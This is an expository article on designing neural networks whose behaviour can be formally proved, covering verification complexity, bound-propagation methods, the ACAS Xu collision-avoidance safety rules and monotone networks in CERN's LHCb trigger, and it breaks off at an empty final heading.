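# Designing neural networks so that their behaviour can be proved

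## What it means to design a network for proof

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Developers usually check how a network behaves by running it on test inputs, but even a network that reads small images has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Most work on formal verification starts with a network that is already trained. Designing a network for proof means first deciding which properties must hold, and then choosing the architecture, the training method or the surrounding software to make a proof feasible.

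### The verification problem

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the problem in its standard form. Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and ψ for a property of the output. The task is to decide whether

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)),

that is, whether ψ holds of the output for every input in X. The set X and the property ψ together make up the specification. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and ψ might require that the label stay the same. Verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, usually attack the opposite question: does X contain an input that breaks ψ? An input of that kind is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds.

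A network small enough to work through by hand shows most of what follows. It has one input and two neurons of a very common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network adds them up:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, the second term is zero and the output is x. When x is negative, the first term is zero and the output is −x. So f computes the absolute value of x, and for x between −1 and 1 its output runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the specification is that the output is at most 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. The network meets it with a margin of 0.5.

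A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier can therefore return "unknown", even for a property as plainly true as this one. The proof or bound that establishes the property is called the certificate. It guarantees only what the specification states, and only if the assumptions behind it hold.

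One of those assumptions, easily overlooked, is that a network computes with exact real numbers. Most verifiers assume this, but the computer that runs the network rounds after every operation. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. They report that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce. Verifying the code itself would account for this rounding, but when they ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases on average and a wrong one in 3 per cent.

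A cryptographic proof can establish which model produced a reply. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model generated a given reply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that this takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of an ordinary run. Such a proof differs from a proof of behaviour because it establishes only where the reply came from, and it would succeed even if the reply broke every rule the developer set.

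The specification for the small network requires a deterministic guarantee, which covers every x in [−1, 1]. A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions, and its meaning depends on what the probability ranges over. Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 inputs at random from [−1, 1] and the output stays below 1.5 on all of them. The engineer can then state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one input in a thousand breaks the limit, because if the failure rate were one in a thousand or more, 3,000 draws would all miss the failures less than 5 per cent of the time. This test works for a network of any size and takes very little compute, but its result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. A network that fails only on a stretch of inputs 0.0001 wide would pass about 86 times in 100, and an attacker would search for that stretch deliberately rather than draw inputs at random.

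### Why ordinary networks resist proof

The sound method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, known in this field as interval bound propagation (IBP). The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, working forward layer by layer. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x. Each ReLU then lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2], and since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier must return "unknown".

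The sum cannot reach 2, because the first ReLU would need x = 1 and the second would need x = −1. Interval analysis misses this because it tracks the range of each neuron but not the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, the resulting slack compounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with intervals at some intermediate layers of networks 256 neurons wide. The output bounds changed by 2.5 to 5.6 in the four-layer networks and by 750 or more in a six-layer one.

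Their tighter method, CROWN, bounds each neuron by straight lines in the original input, which preserves some of the information about how the neurons depend on the same input. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1, which proves the property.

The other remedy is to split the input range. On [0, 1] the second ReLU is always zero, so intervals give [0, 1]. On [−1, 0] the first ReLU is always zero, and intervals give [0, 1] again. The two halves cover every input, so this proves the upper bound of 1.5. Repeating this step wherever the bounds are too loose is called branch and bound, and it makes a verifier complete. It always works eventually because a ReLU has only two states, on and off. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function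 and the remaining question is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

Proof is difficult because each ReLU that can switch doubles the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early verifier for ReLU networks, note that n ReLUs can mean 2ⁿ sub-problems. The networks they tested had 300 ReLUs each, which could mean 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, sub-problems. Their program needed far fewer because many ReLUs don't matter for a given question. But the worst case remains, and there is good reason to think no better algorithm will remove it.

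Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. The NP-complete task is finding a counterexample; proving that none exists is the complementary problem and is just as hard. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof. It relied on guessing a counterexample and checking it, but real numbers can have infinitely many digits, and the proof didn't show that whenever counterexamples exist, one is short enough to check efficiently. Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by guessing which neurons are on and which are off, then using a linear program to check whether a counterexample fits that pattern. They also show that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.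 It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but this is of little use for larger networks.

The small example already shows the difficulty. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies the same pair of ReLUs to differences between inputs, so that each pair computes |xᵢ − xⱼ|. For three inputs between 0 and 1, the sum of the three gaps between them is twice the distance from the smallest to the largest, so it is at most 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 6, and the straight lines that settled the one-input case give 3, so neither method can prove that the sum is at most 2.5 without splitting.

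A network can also take one input for each point of a graph and add up the gaps between inputs whose points are joined by an edge. When all other inputs are fixed, the sum is a convex function of any single input, so moving that input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger sum, never lowers it. The sum therefore reaches its maximum with every input at 0 or 1. Such inputs divide the points into two groups, and the sum is the number of edges between the groups. Proving that the output is at most k therefore means proving that no division cuts more than k edges, which is Max-Cut, a standard NP-hard problem.

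Adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the worst-case difficulty of verifying networks. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, even after noise of a fixed size is added to every weight and bias. The theorem is about the worst starting network, and Soltanalian states explicitly that it does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

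Verification also remains hard in general for narrow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, provided they can be deep. Verification is easier when a network has both few inputs and few layers. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of regions at roughly n to the power (ℓ − 1)·d, for ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. Under a common conjecture in complexity theory, the paper proves that checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method.

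Verification can be even harder for networks running on real hardware. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that verifying quantized networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, against specifications on individual bits is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Still, verification is decidable for feed-forward ReLU networks, unlike for general computer programs.

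### Three routes to a proof

The most direct route is to verify the finished network, as with the split at zero. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the weights stay as training left them, but it can take a lot of computation and may not produce an answer. Manino and colleagues say that leading verifiers can check robustness to small input changes in networks of more than a million neurons, but that networks beyond a few million remain a challenge. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024.

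A second route changes the weights so that a fast verifier succeeds. For example, a developer can give the small network two adjustable weights, a and b, so that it computes a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), and train it to match the absolute value. For positive weights, the largest true output on [−1, 1] is the larger of a and b, but the interval bound is a + b. To prove "at most 1.5" with intervals, the developer has to keep a + b at or below 1.5, and the closest fit to the absolute value is then a = b = 0.75. The proof now succeeds, but at x = 1 the network outputs 0.75 instead of 1. The original weights also met the specification, so accuracy fell only because the interval bound was too loose to prove that they did.

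Certified training applies this principle at scale by minimising a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, so that proofs about the trained network are more likely to succeed. For image classifiers, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes bounding the difference between the correct class's score and the score of each other class. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) observes that the best methods of the time all used crude interval bounds, because tighter bounds make the training problem much harder to optimise, even though they ought to sacrifice less accuracy.

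Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network, of any size or shape, computes the absolute value exactly and also has exact interval bounds on every input range. They also proved that, with just three points on a line to classify, every ReLU network has some true robustness property that intervals cannot prove. However, Baader and colleagues recall an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network.

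The third route is to change the network's components. Suppose a single unit that computes the absolute value directly replaces the two ReLUs, and the verifier has a rule that this unit maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The verifier can then prove the property in one step, without splitting. The network still computes the same function, so how easy it is to prove a property of a function depends on how the network represents that function.

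That makes the proof easy, but the property can still fail. If training may put a weight of 2 on the absolute-value unit, the output reaches 2. To have the property by construction, so that every setting of the weights satisfies it, the developer can wrap the network in a cap. Let g be any network at all and output

1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − g(x)).

A ReLU is never negative, so the output never exceeds 1.5 for any g. When g(x) is below 1.5, the formula returns it unchanged, so the cap doesn't reduce accuracy on the small example. Interval bounds also prove the cap, because they turn a range of [0, 2] for g into [0, 1.5] for the output. Baader and colleagues nest ReLUs in this way to build increasing functions of one variable whose interval bounds are exact.

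The cap guarantees only that the output stays below 1.5, so if g is badly wrong, the output will be too. A ceiling on one number is also about the easiest property to build in. With three inputs, absolute-value units lower the interval bound on the summed gaps from 6 to 3, which is still too loose to prove a limit of 2.5. Baader and colleagues show that even for max(x, y), the larger of two inputs, there is no ReLU network that the tightest neuron-by-neuron bounds analyse exactly on every range.

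A network's structure also has to suit the property to be proved. Froese and colleagues consider input-convex networks, whose architecture forces the output to be a convex function of the input. The Lipschitz constant is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. One version of it can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks but is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks in general. But the Max-Cut network is also input-convex, because it adds up ReLUs with positive weights, so convexity alone does not make it easier to prove an upper bound on the output.

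## Collision-avoidance networks with written safety rules

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the position and speed of its own aircraft with those of a nearby one, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Researchers have tested verifiers on its neural networks since 2017 because the networks are small and experts could write rules for them.

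The original system uses a table instead of a neural network. Engineers computed the table in advance to score every advisory in every encounter, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues say the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern on certified avionics hardware, while the networks that approximate it take up less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each takes the remaining five measurements as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs and outputs five scores.

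*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table entry by entry. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where its advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it is a turn. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a mismatch. Still, evidence about the table doesn't apply to the networks, so they need their own proofs.

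### Rules as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules. Let ρ be the distance to the intruder in feet, θ the direction in which it lies and ψ its heading relative to the aircraft's own, both in radians, and v_own and v_int the two speeds in feet per second. Each advisory has a score y, and COC stands for clear of conflict. The head-on rule concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

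One safety rule for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks covers an intruder that is almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The rule applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, its bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and its heading relative to the aircraft's is at least 3.10 radians. The aircraft must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, because the network recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

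In such an encounter the network must never advise clear of conflict. The slow-intruder rule covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60
⇒ y_COC is not the highest score.

"Clear of conflict" must never rank as the worst of the five options. The strong-turn rule forbids strong turns at every distance, angle and speed. It applies to a single network, which the system uses when vertical separation is large.

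### From days to seconds

Reluplex, the program with which Katz and colleagues first checked these rules, extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input and corrects the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after correcting the same ReLU five times. Once it had split about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

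Reluplex proved the head-on rule for 42 networks in about 11 minutes each on average. But it took just over two days to prove that one particular network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and it ran out of time on the strong-turn rule. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), which checked two rules on all 45 networks, still used a time limit of 20 hours per query.

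By 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 checks: four of the rules on all 45 networks, and the other six on one network each. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, decided every one. The rules hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. One of the hardest checks took the three verifiers between 13 and 18 seconds. The strong-turn rule is false, and each verifier found a counterexample in under two seconds. All three had a graphics processor, so better algorithms don't account for the whole gain. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, is probably the entry that would have surprised people most in 2017.

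The benchmark is still not trivial, because a deliberately simple baseline in the competition decided only about half of the checks. The baseline searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds without any splitting.

### Making the rules hold

Verification finds 47 failures but does not fix them. The slow-intruder rule fails on more networks than any other rule, and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) tries to repair all 34 networks that break it. In this kind of repair, a verifier finds a counterexample, training adjusts the weights until the network handles that input correctly, and the verifier searches again. If a complete verifier finds no more counterexamples, the rule holds. The original training data were unavailable, so the experiments used random inputs and took the original networks' scores as the reference.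 The repaired networks were therefore compared directly with the original networks and only indirectly with the table.

Katz and colleagues had counted 35 violating networks, not 34. Rounding may explain the difference, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and they acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness. They also report that the violations were later found to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. This repair work therefore enforces a rule that the networks arguably never needed to satisfy.

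Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that a loop of training and verification isn't guaranteed to end. Repair can also lower accuracy on inputs that the rules don't cover.

Abstraction-guided training makes the proof part of the training. It divides the inputs that a rule covers into boxes, bounds the network's outputs on each box, and adds a penalty that grows as the bounds reach further into forbidden outputs. It then splits the boxes with the largest penalties. When the total penalty reaches zero, the bounds prove that the network obeys the rule. This is certified training applied to a rule about turns instead of small changes to an image. Leino and colleagues warn that training of this kind may not converge, in which case there is no guarantee.

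Their own method adds a fixed final layer, which avoids both this risk and the loss of accuracy that repair can cause. For each input, the layer checks which rules apply and, if the order of the five scores breaks any of them, rearranges the scores into an order that satisfies them. The rules then hold by construction. The layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules permit it, so it cannot lower accuracy unless the rules contradict the correct answer. In their tests, it added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds of running time, an amount that does not depend on the size of the network. It can enforce every rule except the one that limits the size of the score for "clear of conflict", or nine of the ten, because it controls only the order of the scores.

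This guarantee requires little trade-off, but it is narrow. The head-on rule forbids "clear of conflict" without specifying which way to turn. If the layer overrides a wrong "clear of conflict", the replacement turn depends on what the network learned, and a turn in the wrong direction would still satisfy the rule.

### Architectures that are quicker to check

The structure of two-level lattice networks makes proofs easier. Such a network computes N linear functions of its input, takes the smallest value within each of M groups of these functions, and outputs the largest of the M results. If the specification is that the output never exceeds c, the network can violate it only if every function in some group exceeds c at the same input. A linear program can check this for one group, so M linear programs can decide whether the network meets the specification without any splitting.

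Proving that the output never falls below c is harder, because a counterexample has to bring every group below c at once. Each linear function equals c along a line (or, with more than two inputs, a flat surface), and together these divide the input space into regions where either every input is a counterexample or none is. With two inputs, 64 functions produce at most 2,081 regions. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, they can produce about 8.3 million, so the method depends heavily on having few inputs.

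The 2026 competition included 32 lattice networks with two inputs each, rewritten as ordinary ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues report that four general-purpose verifiers decided all 32 checks within the time limit. SobolBox, a sampling-based program whose "proved" verdicts are not sound, also decided all 32, which suggests the benchmark is easy. The networks were random rather than trained, so the results don't show how accurate a lattice network would be on a real task.

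Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams instead of using neural networks. A binary decision diagram reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and it saves memory by storing repeated parts only once. Each of the system's five tables, one for each previous advisory, takes 944 megabytes. The corresponding diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and give exactly the same advisory at all of the roughly 90 million encounters in a table. The networks for one table are smaller still, at about 0.5 megabytes, but they only approximate it. The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the scores that the system needs when there are several intruders. With a single intruder, it's hard to see what the networks offer to justify the trouble of verifying them.

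### What makes this case easy

When a network has only five inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the individual ReLUs, as PyRAT does on small networks. Cutting each range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, a manageable number. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each range in half would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The inputs also have physical meanings, so an expert can write "straight ahead" as a range of angles. This is harder for networks that take images, because nobody can write "there is a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values.

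The experts' rules don't quite agree with the intended behaviour. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten rules against the tables that the networks are supposed to imitate, and four of the rules fail on at least one table. Two of these failures are less worrying, because Katz and colleagues had applied each rule to a single network, and both rules hold on the table for that network's previous advisory. The other two rules that fail are the slow-intruder rule and the limit on the score for clear of conflict. Today's verifiers prove that all 45 networks respect the score limit, yet Boniol and colleagues report that three of the five tables violate it. This result should be treated with some caution, because their diagrams contain no scores, so the check must have relied on some translation of the rule. If the result is right, the networks provably satisfy a rule that the tables violate, and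 somebody has to decide whether the rule or the tables are wrong.

### What the proofs leave out

The head-on rule covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space, measured by volume. Headings run from −π to π, so 3.12 and −3.12 both describe an intruder flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the rule applies only to positive headings. The two aircraft approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass through the distances the rule covers in about 0.15 seconds. This happens less than a second before they would meet, so a network could satisfy the rule and still warn far too late.

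The ten rules also don't constrain how the scores change from one encounter to the next. The 2026 competition included 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Four verifiers found counterexamples for all 50.

Sensor uncertainty creates a further gap between what is proved and what the system does. Leino and colleagues explain that the real system doesn't know the exact state of an encounter, so it weights the scores for several possible states by their probabilities and picks the advisory with the lowest combined score. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the scores for clear of conflict, left and right are 1, 0 and 3 in one state and 1, 3 and 0 in the other. Clear of conflict is not the best advisory in either state, so the head-on rule holds in both. But the average scores are 1, 1.5 and 1.5,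 so the system advises clear of conflict. A proof about the network at each separate state does not rule this out.

Katz and colleagues also left open whether following the advisories prevents collisions. A proof that it does would have to cover the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next inputs. It would also need assumptions about how quickly the aircraft, or a remote pilot, responds.

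### Certificates and certification

In aviation, certification means a regulator's approval of a product, not a mathematical certificate that a network meets a specification. Regulators have to consider whether the specification is the right one, along with the hardware, the sensors and how people will use the system. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on collision avoidance included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they consider such tests insufficient for a network.

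In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, published a joint report on formal methods for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that a trained model does what its developers intended. Collins has also contributed a benchmark to the verification competition. Its three networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, from up to 800 sensor values. Some of the properties to be checked require that the estimate stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. In 2026 seven verifiers decided all 62 properties, of which 45 hold and 17 fail. Collins presents these networks as a use case for future avionics, and describes checking their correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that they have no unintended functions, which makes a proof one part of the evidence for approval.

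Boniol and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu tables as certified, even though the tables violate some of the written safety rules. A network proved to satisfy all ten rules would still need a regulator's approval before aircraft could use it.

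## Monotone networks in a particle-physics trigger

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output. The architecture of the ACAS Xu networks did not guarantee this, and the networks failed every check for it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, wanted a network that was guaranteed to pass such checks. They use it in the LHCb experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where it helps decide which proton collisions to record.

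### Why the physicists wanted the guarantee

The LHC's detectors produce far more data than anyone can store, so software called a trigger picks the collisions to keep and discards the rest permanently. At LHCb, bunches of protons cross and produce a visible collision about 30 million times a second. The first trigger stage passes on about a million of these crossings, and the next stage keeps about 100,000.

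LHCb mainly studies particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. Such a particle can travel about a centimetre before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products meet some distance from the collision. These products also tend to have high transverse momentum, which is momentum at right angles to the beam. A classifier scores each candidate decay on measurements like these, and the trigger keeps the candidates that score above a threshold.

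Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, explain why an ordinary network does this badly. When stray particles hit the detector material, they create false decay points even further from the collision than the real ones. Extreme displacement is therefore mostly a sign of background in the training data, and the network learns to reject it. This keeps the largest number of real decays, but it loses the longest-lived particles, which are often the ones physicists most want to study. Some theories of dark matter also predict unknown particles that live even longer, and nobody can put examples of them in a training set.

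The physicists therefore required that greater displacement or greater transverse momentum never lower the score. So if the trigger keeps one candidate, it also keeps any otherwise identical candidate that is more displaced.

### The construction

Start with a network f whose output changes by at most λ per unit of change in any one input, a limit that training maintains by rescaling the weights. The score adds a simple term to it:

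s(x) = f(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen inputs).

If one chosen input rises by t, the network's output f can fall by at most λt, while the added term rises by exactly λt, so the score cannot decrease. If several chosen inputs rise together, the same argument applies to them one at a time. This guarantee holds by construction, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

If λ = 1 and f(x) = −0.8x, the score is −0.8x + x = 0.2x, which rises with x even though f falls. The steepest fall the limit allows is f(x) = −x, which gives a flat score of 0, and the steepest rise is f(x) = x, which gives 2x. In general, the slope of the score in a chosen input always lies between 0 and 2λ. Any score with slopes in that range is possible in principle, because subtracting λx from it leaves a function within the limit on f. The developer gives up steeper scores. A larger λ allows them, but makes the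 score more sensitive to measurement errors.

With several inputs, the limit on f depends on how distance is measured. The physicists add up the changes in the individual inputs, which lets each slope of f take any value from −λ to λ regardless of the others. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that a limit based on ordinary straight-line distance would make the range of each slope depend on the others. With λ = 1 and two chosen inputs, f could then fall at a rate of at most about 0.71 in both at once. The score would still be monotone, but it could never be nearly flat in both inputs, even where neither of them matters.

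The trigger software takes logarithms of some measurements and cuts off extreme values before they reach the second-stage networks. Neither step reverses the order of two measurements, so the guarantee also covers the raw values. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could make the score dip slightly where it is nearly flat.

### Results in the trigger

The first-stage network that Kitouni and colleagues describe has four inputs, three layers of 20 neurons and fewer than 1,000 weights, with λ = 2. It runs four times faster on LHCb's graphics processors than the decision-tree model it replaced.

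Physicists measure a trigger by its efficiency, the share of real decays that it keeps. In a simplified version with two inputs, Kitouni and colleagues found that the monotone network was a few per cent less efficient overall than an unconstrained one. But its efficiency was nearly constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), where the unconstrained network's efficiency declined. With all four inputs, the loss of efficiency was small across 41 types of decay. They argue that the real loss is probably negligible, because the comparison assumes that the simulated training data are perfect. That is plausible, since an unconstrained network is freer to fit errors in the simulation, but they tested the networks only on simulated collisions.

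The second stage uses two larger networks, one for pairs of tracks and one for groups of three. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes networks with four hidden layers and about 5,000 weights each. The pair network is monotone in four of its nine inputs and the three-track network in seven of 17. On a simulated type of decay that was not in the training data, the pair network kept more of the highly displaced decays than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (Schulte, Delaney and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated efficiency of about 80 per cent at high transverse momentum, even when the networks are allowed to keep only half the planned number of events. According to the *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time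 Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the new networks perform better than the decision trees used in the LHC's previous run.

These second-stage networks selected real collisions throughout Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022. The LHC is now closed, and the upgraded machine is due to start in 2030 (Conover, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*, 2026). LHCb also ran two smaller networks in Run 3 to identify muons and electrons. These networks limit sensitivity but have no monotone term. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes them as stable in production.

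### A guarantee about inputs, not lifetimes

The physicists care about a particle's lifetime, which is not one of the networks' inputs. The inputs include measurements that tend to rise with lifetime. Delaney and colleagues found that efficiency still drops at very high displacement, because other inputs, in which the network need not be monotone, look more like background there.

For example, let d be a chosen input and v an unconstrained one. With λ = 2, the architecture allows the score d − 2v, which rises with d. But if v rises in step with d in real collisions, the score becomes d − 2d = −d, and more displaced candidates score lower. The theorem still holds, because it only covers changes in d with v fixed.

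*Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulation. In Run 3 an average crossing produced 5.3 visible collisions, up from 1.1 in earlier runs, so the software more often combined tracks from different collisions into a false decay with a very long apparent lifetime. For one type of real decay, the pair network's efficiency fell by about 2.5 percentage points for every picosecond of lifetime beyond four. Adding a training penalty on the link between score and lifetime reduced the fall to about 1.1 points per picosecond, but the penalty does not provide a proof of the network's behaviour.

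Albrecht and colleagues also list several constraints that LHCb applied only from 2022 to 2024, including the one on the total transverse momentum of the three tracks. The physicists changed the specification during the run, even though the rule was simple.

### Training first and checking afterwards

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) start from an ordinary ReLU network instead. At each training step they draw 1,024 random inputs and add a penalty wherever the output falls as a chosen input rises. After training, they solve a mixed-integer linear program to find the smallest slope anywhere in a box of inputs. The program has one variable per ReLU, restricted to 0 or 1, to record whether it is on or off. If the smallest slope is zero or more, the network is monotone throughout the box. Otherwise, they make the penalty ten times stronger and train again.

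The check is needed because violations can be hard to see. One of Liu and colleagues' networks predicted whether a person would reoffend, and its output was supposed to rise with four inputs, such as the number of prior convictions. For one person's record, the network behaved correctly when they varied each of the four inputs separately. Yet an otherwise identical record with lower values on these inputs received a higher risk score.

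Checking a layer of 100 neurons took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores. Deeper networks are harder to check because their slope depends on which combinations of neurons are on along every path through the network. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, each with its own variable, and Liu and colleagues did not expect solvers to finish such a problem within an hour. They therefore cut deep networks into two-layer blocks and require every block to be monotone. This is enough to prove that the whole network is monotone, but it excludes monotone networks that contain a non-monotone block.

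This method needs solver time and sometimes several rounds of training, and its proof covers only the chosen box of inputs. The LHCb construction needs no solver and covers every input, but it caps the slopes. It also replaces ReLU with a function that sorts groups of neuron values, because the score can be flat only where f falls at the full permitted rate, and ReLUs tend to make slopes shallower.

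Nolte and colleagues compared the two on the public datasets that Liu and colleagues had used, taking the older results from the earlier paper:

| Task | Weights, Liu and colleagues | Result | Weights, Nolte and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending within two years (accuracy) | 23,112 | 68.8% | 37 | 69.3% |
| Loan default (accuracy) | 8,502 | 65.2% | 753 | 65.4% |
| Chest disease from X-rays and patient data (accuracy) | 12,792 | 66.3% | 1,043 | 70.0% |
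| Number of comments on a blog post (error, lower is better) | 8,492 | 0.158 | 2,225 | 0.160 |

The weight counts for the X-ray task exclude the much larger standard network that processes the image. The LHCb construction does at least as well on three of the four tasks with far fewer weights, so the guarantee doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here. But if a network with 37 weights can match one with 23,112, the task probably has little structure to learn, and these results provide little evidence about harder problems. Nolte and colleagues also trained networks with layers of 1,024 neurons to fit standard sets of small images perfectly, even with random labels. This shows that the architecture can memorise complicated data, but it doesn't show that the architecture classifies new images well.

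### Why the proof is free

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone as co-NP-complete. In the worst case, this is as hard as proving that an ordinary specification has no counterexample. The LHCb construction avoids the problem by producing only networks of a form that one short argument proves monotone, however many neurons they have.

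This works because monotonicity is a limit on slopes that applies everywhere, and adding a straight line shifts every slope by a known amount. The head-on rule for ACAS Xu, by contrast, forbids one advisory in a small region of the input space, and no single added term would enforce it without changing the advice elsewhere.

The designer also has to know what each constrained input represents and in which direction it should move the score. In the X-ray task, the predicted chance of disease can never fall as the patient's age or number of follow-up examinations rises. The image consists of tens of thousands of pixel values, and there is no pixel for which a brighter value always means that disease is more likely. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the image, which carries most of the medical evidence. For the same reason, monotonicity in prior convictions would not stop a model that predicts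 reoffending from being racially biased through its other inputs.

### Other properties built into the architecture

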